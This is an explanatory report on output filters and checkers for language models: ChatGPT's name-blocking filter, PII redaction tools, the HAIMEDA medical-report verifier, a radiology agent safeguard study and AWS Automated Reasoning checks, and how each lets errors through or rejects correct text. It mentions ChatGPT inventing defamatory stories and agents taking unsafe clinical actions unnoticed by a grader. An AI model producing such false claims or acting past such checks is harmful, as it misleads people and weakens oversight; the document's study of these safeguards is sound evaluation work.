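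## The list of blocked names in ChatGPT

A filter in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT blocked harmless text, whereas the CrowdStrike validator had let a bad file through. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), it would start a reply, stop partway, delete what it had written and show the message "I'm unable to produce a response".

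A user who typed the name anywhere in a message got the same error, and the chat ended. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Users soon found that the names Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza were also blocked.

The model itself could write all these names. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reported that they caused no errors in OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build the same models into their own products. A separate program in ChatGPT must therefore have been stopping the replies. OpenAI has not published the program's rule, but the Journal described its behaviour as deleting the reply and printing the error message if the text mentions "David Mayer".

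### From a mayor's complaint to a blocked name

The story probably begins with Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia. In early 2023, members of the public told him that ChatGPT was naming him as a guilty party in a bribery scandal at Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank. Hood had worked there, but he had reported the bribes. Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023) says that his lawyers wrote to OpenAI on 21 March and gave it 28 days to correct the errors.

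Accounts of what happened next differ. Ars Technica reported that OpenAI agreed within the 28 days to filter out the false statements, and suggested that the name filter may date from then. But Hood told The Courier, a local newspaper, that OpenAI ignored the letter at first and, after several reminders, replied aggressively and relied on a small disclaimer on its website. It later corrected the story in the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older version return an error when someone asked about his past. Hood dropped the case mainly because of the cost, though the changes had also reduced the damages he could expect. Wilding (2024), of the University of Technology Sydney, dates the news of his decision to February 2024.

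The block on Hood's name existed by mid-2023. According to *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* on the technology blog Techdirt, a Techdirt reader described it about a month after Hood threatened to sue, and Ars Technica came across it around the same time. In *David Mayer bug! Triggers error sending his name*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user pointed out that somebody had raised the name David Faber on the forum four months earlier. Yet *Incident 855* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates the incident to 30 November 2024, about a year and a half after the first sightings.

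People complained about these false rejects, but the error message gave no explanation and looked like an ordinary technical fault. Few people outside Australia had reason to ask about Brian Hood. The problem became news only when the filter blocked a common name.

### What OpenAI confirmed and what reporters inferred

OpenAI first said in general terms that ChatGPT might sometimes withhold information about people "to protect their privacy". Techdirt found that by Monday 2 December ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again. The next day, OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name and prevented it from appearing in responses". It later confirmed that it had fixed the fault. A spokesman told The New York Times, for its article *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024), that the company did not comment on individual cases.

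OpenAI has confirmed that one of its tools could keep a name out of ChatGPT's replies and that this tool flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. It has not explained how the mistake happened, when it began to block names, or why it blocked the other five.

Reporters inferred that OpenAI was blocking the names of people about whom ChatGPT had invented damaging stories. This explanation fits some of the names better than others.

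| Name | Who he is | Known complaint about ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue in 2023 over the bribery story |
| Jonathan Turley | American law professor | Wrote in April 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him; did not sue |
| Guido Scorza | Italian lawyer and data protection expert | Wrote in 2023 about using European law to have his data deleted |
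| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | None; he says he did not ask for a block |
| David Faber | American television news presenter | None |
| David Mayer | Several possible people | None; OpenAI called the block a mistake |

Mark Walters, an American radio host, is a counterexample. He sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, but ChatGPT wrote his name normally when Ars Technica tried it. Techdirt accused Ars Technica of claiming to know the reasons for the blocks when it was only speculating like everyone else. The Ars Technica reporter, Benj Edwards, replied in the comments that OpenAI reads his articles and had not disputed this one. OpenAI's silence is weak evidence, because the company wouldn't discuss individual cases with anybody. Hood's account is stronger evidence, because he was a party to the dispute and says the error message followed his complaint. The link between complaints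 and blocks is well supported for Hood, likely for Turley, and a guess for Zittrain and Faber.

Asking ChatGPT why a name is blocked doesn't help. When The New York Times asked why it had been unable to write Mayer's name, it replied that it wasn't sure what had happened. There is no reason to expect a model to have information about an external filter on its text.

The latest dated test of the filter seems to be from April 2025, when MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, repeatedly asked ChatGPT who Jonathan Turley was and got the old error message each time. It is unknown whether the block still exists in late 2026. OpenAI has replaced the models behind ChatGPT several times since then, but replacing a model would not by itself remove a filter outside it.

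### Why a name is a poor test for a false statement

If the reporters are right about the purpose, OpenAI wanted to stop ChatGPT from making false and damaging statements about particular people. The filter checked for their names instead, which is a specification error. The rule is also a brittle pattern, because such a statement can appear without the person's full name.

Suppose a chatbot has claimed that a mayor called Anna Berg went to prison for fraud, when in fact she reported the fraud. The company then blocks every reply that contains "Anna Berg". The table shows what this rule would do with six invented replies.

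| Reply | Is it acceptable? | What the rule does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna Berg, the mayor, went to prison for fraud." | No, false | Blocks it | Right |
| "Mayor Berg went to prison for fraud." | No, false | Passes it | False accept |
| "Carl Holm, the previous mayor, went to prison for fraud." | No, also false | Passes it | False accept |
| "Anna Berg, the mayor, reported the fraud." | Yes, true | Blocks it | False reject |
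| A class list that includes a pupil called Anna Berg | Yes, harmless | Blocks it | False reject |
| "The mayor reported the fraud." | Yes, true | Passes it | Right |

The company could block "Berg" instead. That would catch the second reply, but it would also block replies about everyone else called Berg, including the composer Alban Berg, and it would still miss the invented story about Carl Holm. Or the company could block the name only when the word "fraud" appears near it. That would let the class list through but block the true sentence about Anna Berg.

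Hood's case had this difficulty. He told The Courier that some paragraphs in ChatGPT's answers were entirely correct, with the right names, dates and places, but that the answers also claimed he had gone to jail. The true and false stories both contain his name, his employer and the word "bribery". They differ in who did what, which a list of words cannot represent.

A text match also makes it hard to tell whom a rule is about. Some users thought the blocked David Mayer was David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family. The Wall Street Journal considered this unlikely because ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild". But that name doesn't contain "David Mayer", so the filter would have allowed it whoever the target was. De Rothschild told The Guardian that he had not asked for his name to be removed, which is more useful evidence.

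Another candidate was a theatre historian in Manchester called David Mayer. A Chechen militant on a terrorism watch list had used the same name as an alias. According to the historian's family, the confusion disrupted his travel, froze his payments and blocked his academic correspondence. The New York Times reports that such problems continued until he died in 2023, aged 94. OpenAI would not say whether his case was connected to the filter. Either way, the watch list shows how much harm a name match can do when it controls something more important than a chatbot's reply.

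OpenAI had reasonable grounds for using the filter. It was easy to add, it worked immediately, and for the exact name it was more reliable than asking a model not to repeat a story. It may also have helped OpenAI legally, since Hood said the company's changes made a trial harder to justify.

Much of the harm from the blocks fell on people outside OpenAI. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, complains that OpenAI dealt with a false story about him by "erasing the individuals in question". ChatGPT had generated a story that he committed harassment on a student trip to Alaska that never took place, citing a Washington Post article that did not exist. For more than a year afterwards, anyone who looked him up in ChatGPT got an error. Blocking a name in ChatGPT also doesn't remove a false story from other products. The Washington Post found in 2023 that Microsoft's Bing, which used an OpenAI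 model, repeated the accusation, and in 2024 OpenAI's API still had no filter on names.

Wilding wrote in February 2024 that the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT no longer gave the false account about Hood, but ChatGPT was still refusing to write his name that December.

### Measured error rates of pattern filters

Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the name filter's error rates, because the company has not published how many replies it stopped or how many of those it stopped by mistake. Researchers have measured the error rates of similar filters, which find personal data such as names and phone numbers so that a company can remove it before text reaches a model.

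*Redacting Personal Data* (2026) tested four designs on 100 documents containing 900 pieces of personal data of nine types, along with 600 business terms that the filter should leave alone. One design used only regular expressions and a list of known names. It missed 100 of the 900 items (a false accept rate of 11.1%) and masked none of the business terms (a false reject rate of zero).

All 100 misses were names of referees, people who could vouch for the person the document was about. The filter missed them because they were not on its list and a name has no fixed format. It caught every email address, phone number, postal address and date of birth, as well as every name of the person the document was about, which it had in advance. If each document named one referee, as seems likely from the numbers, the filter caught 89% of the data but did not fully clean any document.

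The three designs that added a language-processing model caught all 900 items. They were slower, taking 13 to 38 milliseconds for a typical call compared with 0.2, though a user would hardly notice either delay. They also needed a list of exceptions to keep them from masking the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person's name.

One of the three was Presidio, free software from Microsoft that developers often use for this job. *Hardening x402* (2026) explains that Presidio uses patterns to find items with a fixed format, such as card numbers, and a small language-processing model to find names. Its overall results therefore reflect both methods, but the results for each type of data still show where the patterns work. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) found that Presidio detected every email address without a false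 alarm but often missed locations.

Patterns do worse when the format is clear but the meaning depends on context. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that only 51% of the items Presidio flagged as birth dates were correct, because Presidio's rule matches any date. The paper presents a competing tool, so its comparison may favour that tool, but *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information* also reports many false alarms on dates.

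Results also depend heavily on the kind of text. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) ran Presidio on conversations between pupils and maths tutors, where it often mistook mathematical notation for personal data. Presidio found 74.7% of the personal data, but only 25.4% of its flags were correct. At those rates, conversations containing 1,000 personal details would produce 747 correct flags and about 2,200 incorrect ones. A company that masked everything flagged would remove much of the mathematics from the lessons.

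A filter's measured accuracy also depends on how detections are scored. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that Presidio found every American social security number in two deliberately different sets of text. In *PIIBench* (2026), which combines text from many sources, Presidio scored close to zero on social security numbers and found none of the 23 credit card numbers. The results differ partly because *PIIBench* counts a detection only if the filter marks exactly the right characters and gives the right type, while *Mind the Gap* accepts looser matches and describes its results as an optimistic upper bound. A filter that marks one extra character fails the strict test but may still hide the number.

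An average can also hide the most harmful misses. In *REDACT* (2026), a test in several languages, Presidio found only 7% of the most sensitive personal data, while the large language models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 74% and 77%. Pattern filters can fail when someone tries to get past them, and Presidio found only 7% of the disguised details in *REDACT*.

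## A rule-based checker for medical device reports

HAIMEDA, a system developed at the University of Bamberg in Germany, uses text patterns to check whether a model has copied facts correctly. A small language model drafts reports on damaged medical devices, and a set of checks covers both the information the model receives and the text it writes. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) measured how many planted errors these checks caught.

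HAIMEDA's user is a sworn expert witness who assesses damaged devices for insurers, courts and public authorities. The law and his contracts forbid him from sending case files to an outside company, so the system runs entirely on his own computer. This limits it to a small model with 8 billion parameters, which the developers trained further on 899 of his earlier reports.

### One report from input to signature

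Suppose the expert is reporting on an infusion pump damaged by a burst water pipe. He works chapter by chapter and enters what he knows, such as the type of device, its serial number and a description of the damage.

Before the model writes anything, the input check tests whether the required information is there. A serious omission stops the process, and a minor one produces a warning. Some rules accept alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, the input is sufficient if it contains either

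- the device type, serial number and category, or
- the category, a description of the damage and the party involved.

If the water has made the serial number unreadable, the expert can still meet the second condition.

The model then drafts the chapter in about 14 seconds. A program uses regular expressions to extract the dates, numbers and identifiers from both the input and the draft, and compares the two lists. A value that appears only in the draft may be an invention, and one that appears only in the input may be an omission. The program recognises more than 15 date formats, so it matches 03.11.2024 with 2024-11-03. In an example from *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, the input contains the identifier BF-1HTJ0, which ends in a zero, and the draft has BF-1HTJO, which ends in the letter O. The program flags this difference, which a human reader could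 easily miss.

Whole statements need another method because the model rarely repeats the input word for word. A second, much smaller model turns each statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program combines several measures of similarity, including the number of shared words, into a score. By default, a statement counts as supported only if it scores above 45% and the measures agree to some extent.

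Finally, the expert sees the draft with coloured marks. In *Leveraging AI in Data-Sensitive Domains*, the master's thesis behind the paper, Sigloch (2025) explains that green means correct, red means possibly false, and violet means that the system has already replaced the value. Missing values appear in a list below the text. The expert corrects the chapter and remains responsible for the report. If the checker wrongly rejects a correct value, the system could replace it with a wrong one. The editor keeps the original value so that the expert can restore it.

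Sigloch first tried logic solvers for these comparisons. The solvers could process only short inputs, and the formulas became hard to read and debug once they had to cover many date formats. Sigloch replaced the solvers with text patterns.

All these checks compare the draft with what the expert entered. If he mistypes the serial number, the same wrong number appears in both the input and the draft, and the draft passes, much as CrowdStrike's validator compared a file with a definition that was itself wrong. A program that only checks whether a value appears somewhere in the input would also accept the purchase date where the damage date belongs.

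### What the checks caught

Sigloch and Benzmüller ran each component 100 times on three kinds of material: correct statements from real reports, text with planted errors, and text with important information removed. They planted errors by changing values or inserting plausible but false statements.

| What was checked | Method | Invented content caught | Missing content caught |
|---|---|---|---|
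| Input | Logical rules | Not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | Text patterns | 83% | 90% |
| Short phrases | Semantic rules | 76% | 90% |
| Statements | Similarity scores | 72% | 65% |

The text patterns thus accepted 17% of invented values. If the model invents ten values in a report, one or two will typically get through. Comparing two dates or two numbers is simple, but the program has to find a value before it can compare it. Sigloch attributes the misses to gaps in the patterns and thinks better patterns could bring the detection rate close to 100%. That may be true for formats somebody has thought of, but each new pattern may also match harmless text.

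Statements are harder to check because a false one can closely resemble a true one. "The pump failed before water entered the housing" and "The pump failed after water entered the housing" differ by one word, but an insurer might pay for only one of these failures. The model also picked up stock phrases from the old reports that suit the chapter but may be wrong for the case. Omissions are harder still because the draft contains no sentence to compare, so the program must infer the omission from the lack of a good match.

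These rates are approximate, partly because 100 runs is a small sample. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to catch than the model's own errors.

### The missing false reject rate

The tests included correct statements, so the researchers could have counted how many of them the program wrongly flagged. That number does not appear in the paper, its appendix or the thesis's evaluation. The researchers say they set the similarity threshold to balance wrongly flagging correct statements against missing incorrect ones, but they published results only for the incorrect statements.

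Without the false reject rate, we can't tell how good the checker is. A program that flagged every value would catch every invented value and be useless. Suppose a set of drafts contains 400 values, 20 of them invented. At a detection rate of 83%, the program flags about 17 of the 20. If it also flags 2% of the 380 correct values, the expert has about 8 false alarms to dismiss. If it flags 20% of them, he has 76, and he may start dismissing flags without reading them.

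### A safety rule that passes when it should not

The input check's score of 100% looks like the strongest result, but one of the paper's own rules shows how little it guarantees. The rule concerns safety. If the text contains a critical keyword, the expert must also give a failure mode (how the device failed) and a regulatory risk class. In logical form, the rule is

(no critical keyword) or (failure mode given and risk class given).

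The input satisfies the rule if either half is true. The table shows the rule's results for some invented inputs, assuming the list of critical keywords includes "overdose".

| What the expert writes | Failure mode and risk class | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The pump caused an overdose." | Given | Satisfied | Right |
| "The pump caused an overdose." | Missing | Violated | Right |
| "The pump delivered five times the set dose." | Missing | Satisfied | False accept |
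| "The damage did not lead to an overdose." | Missing | Violated | False reject |

The third input describes the same danger as the first two, but without the listed word. The first half of the rule is therefore true, so the input passes vacuously, and the program doesn't require a failure mode or a risk class. The expert gets no warning, as with a report about a scratched casing, and the model goes on to write the chapter.

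The program evaluates the formula correctly, but the formula relies on a brittle list of words to identify danger. Such lists are especially unreliable in German, the language of these reports, because German joins nouns into single words. A filter that looks for the whole word "Brand" (fire) will miss "Kabelbrand" (cable fire).

The 100% means that the program noticed every time required information was missing. Sigloch says it reflects "complete coverage of defined rule patterns", which is accurate but easy to misread. The result can't show whether the rules require the right things or whether the keyword list is long enough. To test the list, someone would have to collect descriptions of dangerous faults written by people who had never seen the list. It would also help to count how often the rule passes only because it found no keyword.

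The published algorithm allows another kind of vacuous pass. Its final test checks whether the input meets every required condition that the program has evaluated, so a condition that the program never evaluated can't fail. The input would pass even if the program had evaluated no conditions. The paper does not report that this has happened, and other parts of the software may prevent it, but the final test by itself does not. A safer test would also confirm that the program had evaluated every required condition.

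### What the expert gained

The expert completed three reports with HAIMEDA and three of similar scope without it. The average times leave out work that the system doesn't affect, such as inspecting the device and phoning witnesses.

| Task | Without HAIMEDA | With HAIMEDA |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| Research | 3 hours | 2 hours |
| Final review | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Total | 10 hours | 7 hours |

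The expert saved 30% of his time even though his final review took twice as long. Sigloch attributes the longer review to the need to verify text written by a model. False alarms may also have lengthened it. The expert found the correction process slow at times. The thesis rates the detection of dates, numbers and identifiers at 4.5 out of 5, and the checking of statements at 2.5.

With one expert and six reports, the saving could partly be due to which cases happened to fall in which group. The expert had also helped define what the system should do, so he was not a typical new user, but he still needed "extensive explaining" of how the checks worked. He rated the system's usability at 62.5 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire, slightly below the average of 68. The timings also don't show whether the finished reports contained more or fewer errors than before.

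Sigloch and Benzmüller acknowledge most of these limits. They add that the results depend on how well the rules and patterns cover this one field, and that they did not test the system with individual components removed. They also did not measure whether the expert came to trust the drafts too much. This matters because his reading is the only check on invented values that the patterns miss.

### A simulation that counted false rejects

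*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Charité hospital in Berlin, reports the kind of figure that HAIMEDA's evaluation lacks, though it used synthetic patients rather than a working hospital system. The researchers gave six language models office tasks from a radiology department, such as recording whether anyone had told the treating doctor about a finding. Each model worked through 91 versions of 48 cases under three levels of protection, for a total of 1,638 runs. The researchers counted a run as a serious failure if the model recorded something that could immediately affect a patient's care, such as a finding on the wrong side of the body.

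| Protection | Runs with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Basic permissions only | 19.4% |
| Permissions and 11 fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Permissions, rules and a language model as checker | 13.2% |

The fixed rules reduced serious errors by 2.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 6.1 points to an increase of 0.5, so they may have had no effect. Adding the second language model reduced serious errors by a further 3.5 points, and the confidence interval for that reduction excludes zero.

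Between 64% and 68% of the actions that the safeguards blocked would have caused no violation. That doesn't mean they blocked the same share of all correct actions. One reason for the mistaken blocks may be that the system rejected any claim about a report's status for which nobody had written a rule. HAIMEDA's keyword rule instead passes whatever it doesn't recognise.

The mistaken blocks did little visible damage. The system returned each blocked action with a reason, the model could revise it twice, and the researchers detected no fall in the share of tasks completed correctly. A false reject does less harm when a model has to deal with it than when an expert does.

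The rules had particular trouble with misleading documents. In 43 of the 91 versions, the researchers planted a plausible but misleading statement in one document, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side of the body. Of the false statements the models then recorded, 58% cited the altered document. A rule can confirm that a cited document exists and is the latest version, but this doesn't show that its contents are true.

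A checker can also catch most errors but miss one kind completely. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors in recordings of AI agents working with health records on a test server. The test's own rule-based grader caught 91% of them, but it accepted all 38 recordings in which the agent ordered a treatment or test without first looking up the laboratory result it needed. The grader examined the orders and final answers but had no rule about the steps before them.

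## Company policies turned into logic: Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

HAIMEDA's developer replaced logic solvers with text patterns. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which uses a logic solver to test whether a chatbot's answer agrees with a company's written policy, for example on refunds or parental leave. Language models translate ordinary text into logic for the solver.

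In December 2024, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) introduced the service and promised "a verifiable proof" that an answer is accurate. When the full version followed, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) offered "mathematically rigorous guarantees". These descriptions fit the service's last step, in which a solver works out what follows from a set of formulas. But language models handle most of the earlier work, and they can make mistakes.

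### From handbook to rules

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, the paper behind the service by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the software turns a company's uploaded document into logic. The software splits the document into passages. A language model turns each passage into variables, such as the number of days since purchase, and if-then rules that use them. Each variable has a description in plain English. If a rule breaks the syntax of the logic language, the model gets the error message and tries again. The software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and joins all the rules into one policy. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

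People can then review the draft rules, either as logic or as English sentences that a program builds from templates. To correct a rule, they can edit it directly or describe the mistake and let a language model fix it. For documents in legal or narrative prose, AWS's *create automated reasoning policy* suggests asking a language model to rewrite the text as clear rules before uploading it. This may help the software extract the rules, but it adds another translation that could change their meaning.

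Exceptions in a policy often cause problems. An and colleagues tested the service on the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. The policy begins with a general rule that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated cannot get a refund. A later section lists exceptions, including one for passengers whom the airline refused to let on board. The service turned both passages into rules without connecting them, so one rule denied these passengers a refund and the other granted it.

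### From answer to verdict

When the chatbot answers a question, several language models (three in the paper) each translate the question and answer into the policy's variables. They separate the premises (the facts of the case) from the claims (the answer's conclusions from those facts). A solver compares the translations, and the share that agree becomes a confidence score. If the score reaches a threshold the customer sets, the solver tests each claim against the rules.

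The table shows the seven possible verdicts for an invented shop. Its policy is that a customer can have a refund within 30 days with a receipt, and not otherwise.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the premises and the rules | The customer bought the item 10 days ago and has the receipt; the chatbot promises a refund |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts the rules | The customer bought it 40 days ago; the chatbot promises a refund |
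| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false, depending on facts nobody has stated | The customer bought it 10 days ago and does not mention a receipt; the chatbot promises a refund |
| Impossible | The premises contradict each other or the rules, or the rules conflict | The customer claims both to have the receipt and never to have received one |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree | The customer has "had it for two weeks", which could mean since purchase or since delivery |
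| No translations | The models cannot express some or all of the text in the policy's variables | The customer asks whether the shop sells umbrellas |
| Too complex | The text is too long or complicated to process | The chatbot's reply contains hundreds of connected claims |

"Satisfiable" is often the most informative verdict. In an example from An and colleagues, a senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to enter a park, and the chatbot says no. The low-season price of $37.50 comes to $35.75 after the 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax. But the park also sells credit at 60 cents per dollar, and using it reduces the discount to 25%. The solver found that $15 of credit brings the total to $35.34, so the senior can get in. Two Claude models from 2025 called the chatbot's answer correct, and both dismissed the credit without working out the price.

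AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* explains that the service returns findings but does not block anything, so the customer's application controls what happens to each answer. Whether the system fails open or closed therefore depends on the customer's code. An application that stops only "invalid" answers will let through every answer that the service couldn't translate.

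A "valid" verdict also covers only the parts of the text that the models translated. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* illustrates this limit with a student whose fake doctor's note may pass as genuine. According to AWS, the service will probably list "fake doctor's note" as an untranslated premise, so developers will see the warning only if they check that field. When a reply contains several claims, the overall result is the worst verdict, but the published ranking of verdicts leaves out "no translations". A developer who reads only the overall result could therefore see "valid" for a reply that the service checked only in part.

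The warning also appears only if someone mentions the missing fact. The shop doesn't take back opened cosmetics, but if a customer asks about returning a lipstick without saying that it is open, the check has no untranslated text to report.

### Two figures of 99%

AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy". AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* applies this figure to unambiguous translations, so it doesn't cover answers that the models translated in conflicting ways. An and colleagues report over 99% "soundness", which they define as 1 minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals. They acknowledge that a checker that approved nothing would score 100%, and they also report recall, the share of valid statements that the service recognises as valid.

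The researchers started from ConditionalQA, a public set of questions about policy documents with human-labelled answers. To create wrong answers, they removed necessary conditions, reversed conclusions or combined contradictory ones. The final set had 377 valid statements and 186 others, and they ran each three times, giving 1,689 decisions.

The table compares the service at several settings with some alternatives. A "judge" here is a language model that reads the document and decides whether the answer is valid. SelfCheckGPT generates several answers and checks whether they are consistent, and LINC is another system that translates text into logic.

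| Checker | Wrong approvals (of 558) | Right approvals (of 1,131) | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, all three translations must agree | 10 | 169 (14.9%) | 99.4% |
| AWS, two of three must agree | 14 | 191 (16.9%) | 99.2% |
| AWS, one translation | 27 | 317 (28.0%) | 98.4% |
| Three judges, all must agree | 30 | 366 (32.4%) | 98.2% |
| One judge with extended reasoning | 49 | 622 (55.0%) | 97.1% |
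| SelfCheckGPT | 118 | 976 (86.3%) | 93.0% |
| LINC | 1 | 75 (6.6%) | 99.9% |

At its strictest setting, the AWS service had a false accept rate of 1.8% and a false reject rate of 85%. Ten of its 179 approvals (5.6%) were wrong. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. LINC made fewer wrong approvals but failed to produce a verdict in 696 cases, compared with 5 for the AWS service.

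In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, 500 of them wrong, these rates mean that the AWS service would approve about 1,420 right answers and 9 wrong ones, and leave about 8,570 for revision or for a person. The single judge with extended reasoning would approve about 5,225 right answers and 44 wrong ones. Wrong answers would make up 0.6% of the service's approvals and 0.8% of the judge's, so the service lets through fewer errors mainly because it approves far fewer answers. It may still be the better choice for a bank, where one false promise can cost more than many reviews. An and colleagues defend the low recall on these grounds.

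The researchers used the rules as the software had drafted them, without human corrections, so the results include errors from both the drafting and the translation. This makes the test more realistic. But they treated the documents themselves as correct, so the test could not reveal a rule that had gone out of date. They also acknowledge that their artificial errors may differ from those that models make in practice. Because they ran each statement three times, the ten wrong approvals could come from as few as four statements.

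An answer that fails the check can go back to the chatbot's model along with the solver's explanation. Using human-corrected policies from six businesses, An and colleagues found that three rounds of revision raised the share of "valid" answers from 9% to 46%. The service itself judged the revised answers, so more of them passed the check, but more were not necessarily right. There is some evidence, though, that the service still rarely approved answers the source didn't support. The ConditionalQA set includes 14 questions that people had marked as unanswerable from the document. After up to ten rounds of revision, the service approved an answer to one of them, while the four alternatives approved between 9 and 14.

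### When several translations agree

Translation errors can be simple. If the description of a variable for length of service doesn't mention units, a model may record "2 years" as 2 months instead of 24. A model may also record an interest rate of 5% as 5 instead of 0.05. AWS calls variable descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy and advises customers to include units and common synonyms in them.

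Comparing translations from three models catches a mistake that only one of them makes. In the ConditionalQA test, requiring all three to agree reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also reduced right approvals from 317 to 169. The models can all make the same mistake because they read the same variable descriptions, and comparing their translations won't catch it. Nor will it correct a wrong rule.

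The solver's verdict doesn't reveal a bad translation either. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, studied translations that are wrong but lead to the same verdict as the right one. For example, "x is greater than 5" and "x is less than 5" mean different things, but a solver reports that each can be true. A checker that sees only the verdict must give both translations the same score. It therefore does no better than a coin toss at telling them apart, or 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. (The score is the chance that a right translation gets a higher rating than a wrong one, with ties counting as half.)

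On 950 translations written by language models, a vote among five translations scored 0.863, and a language model trained to spot wrong translations scored 0.961. The AWS service computes a verdict and also compares translations, so the voting score is the closer guide to how well it works. Several of the researchers work at AWS, so this is not independent evidence.

*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), also from AWS, reports a more serious weakness in voting. Experts judged the formulas that different methods chose for 20 statements about cloud security. Majority voting chose an unsafe formula, one that permits something the statement forbids, for 5 of the 20.

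Their alternative orders the candidate formulas from strict to loose. For the statement "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated," a strict formula might require security certificates from both sides and a signed token, a looser one the certificates alone, and the loosest any valid credential. The program starts with a strict formula that meets the requirement and moves to a looser one only if a language model judges that the extra cases permitted would still meet it. If the model wrongly rejects a step, the final rule is stricter than necessary, but a security hole can arise only if the model wrongly allows one.

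This method chose no unsafe formula in the 20 cases. In a further 152 cases, the researchers confirmed three unsafe choices. There may have been more, because they inspected only the cases that a language model had flagged.

Conflicting translations of a requirement can show that its wording is unclear. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) presents VERIMED, a system that translates each requirement five times and uses a solver to test whether the translations mean the same thing. Of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine, 12 produced conflicting translations. Two of the requirements set different limits for detecting air in the blood, one for flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and the other for "200 to 400 mL/min". The translations differed on which limit applies at exactly 200. The solver identified that value, and a language model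 rewrote the text to remove the ambiguity. After up to five rounds, all 12 requirements produced consistent translations.

Consistent translations can still be wrong, because the language model may have interpreted a requirement differently from the engineers. VERIMED therefore shows the rewritten requirement to a person. Hall and Eiers state that they do not directly measure whether the formulas match the intended meaning. They also planted one fault in each of the 64 requirements, such as reversing what the machine should do when the dialysis fluid is too cold. Every faulty set was still free of contradictions. Comparing each faulty requirement with the original revealed 63 of the 64 faults, but this works only if someone has a correct original.

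AWS's guide *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* contains a boundary error of this type. Its sample company gives parental leave to full-time employees with "12+ months" of service, and the guide shows how to repair a policy that lacks this condition. The repaired rule requires more than 12 months, so it leaves out an employee with exactly 12. Mathematicians who use proof assistants have a similar problem when the formal statement differs from the theorem they meant to prove.

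### When the handbook changes

In the example of the invented shop, the rules start out right and then go out of date. The shop uploads its handbook, the software correctly extracts the 30-day limit, and the shop tests the policy and puts it into use. In March the shop cuts the limit to 14 days and updates the handbook but not the checker. A customer with a receipt then asks about an item bought 20 days ago.

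| Chatbot's answer | Correct under the new handbook? | Verdict with the 30-day rule | Verdict with a 14-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You can have a refund." | No | Valid (false accept) | Invalid |
| "You can't have a refund." | Yes | Invalid (false reject) | Valid |

The translation is easy, so all three models will probably agree on it, giving a confidence score of 1.0. The service also returns the rule that supports its verdict, which AWS recommends keeping as "mathematically verifiable proof of validity". The proof is correct, but it shows only that the answer follows from the old rule.

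An application that rewrites rejected answers would make this worse. AWS suggests sending the chatbot's model the rules its answer contradicts so that it can correct the answer. In this case, the model would receive the 30-day rule and might replace its correct refusal with the outdated promise. Hall and Eiers found that specific counterexamples from a solver raised the share of answers the solver accepted from 55% to 98.5%. A model might follow feedback from an outdated rule just as readily.

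A policy has a working draft, which staff can edit, and numbered versions, which nobody can change. To update the live checker, staff have to change the rule in the draft, test it, and save a new version, which requires an explicit request, as AWS's *CreateAutomatedReasoningPolicyVersion* shows. They then have to attach that version to the live system, as AWS's *Deploy your Automated Reasoning policy in your application* describes. If someone corrects the draft but forgets to save and attach a new version, the draft will show 14 days while the live system still uses 30.

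Fixed versions have advantages too. They prevent a half-finished edit from affecting customers, and they let the shop look up which rule was in force on a given date, which the Oregon hospital often couldn't do.

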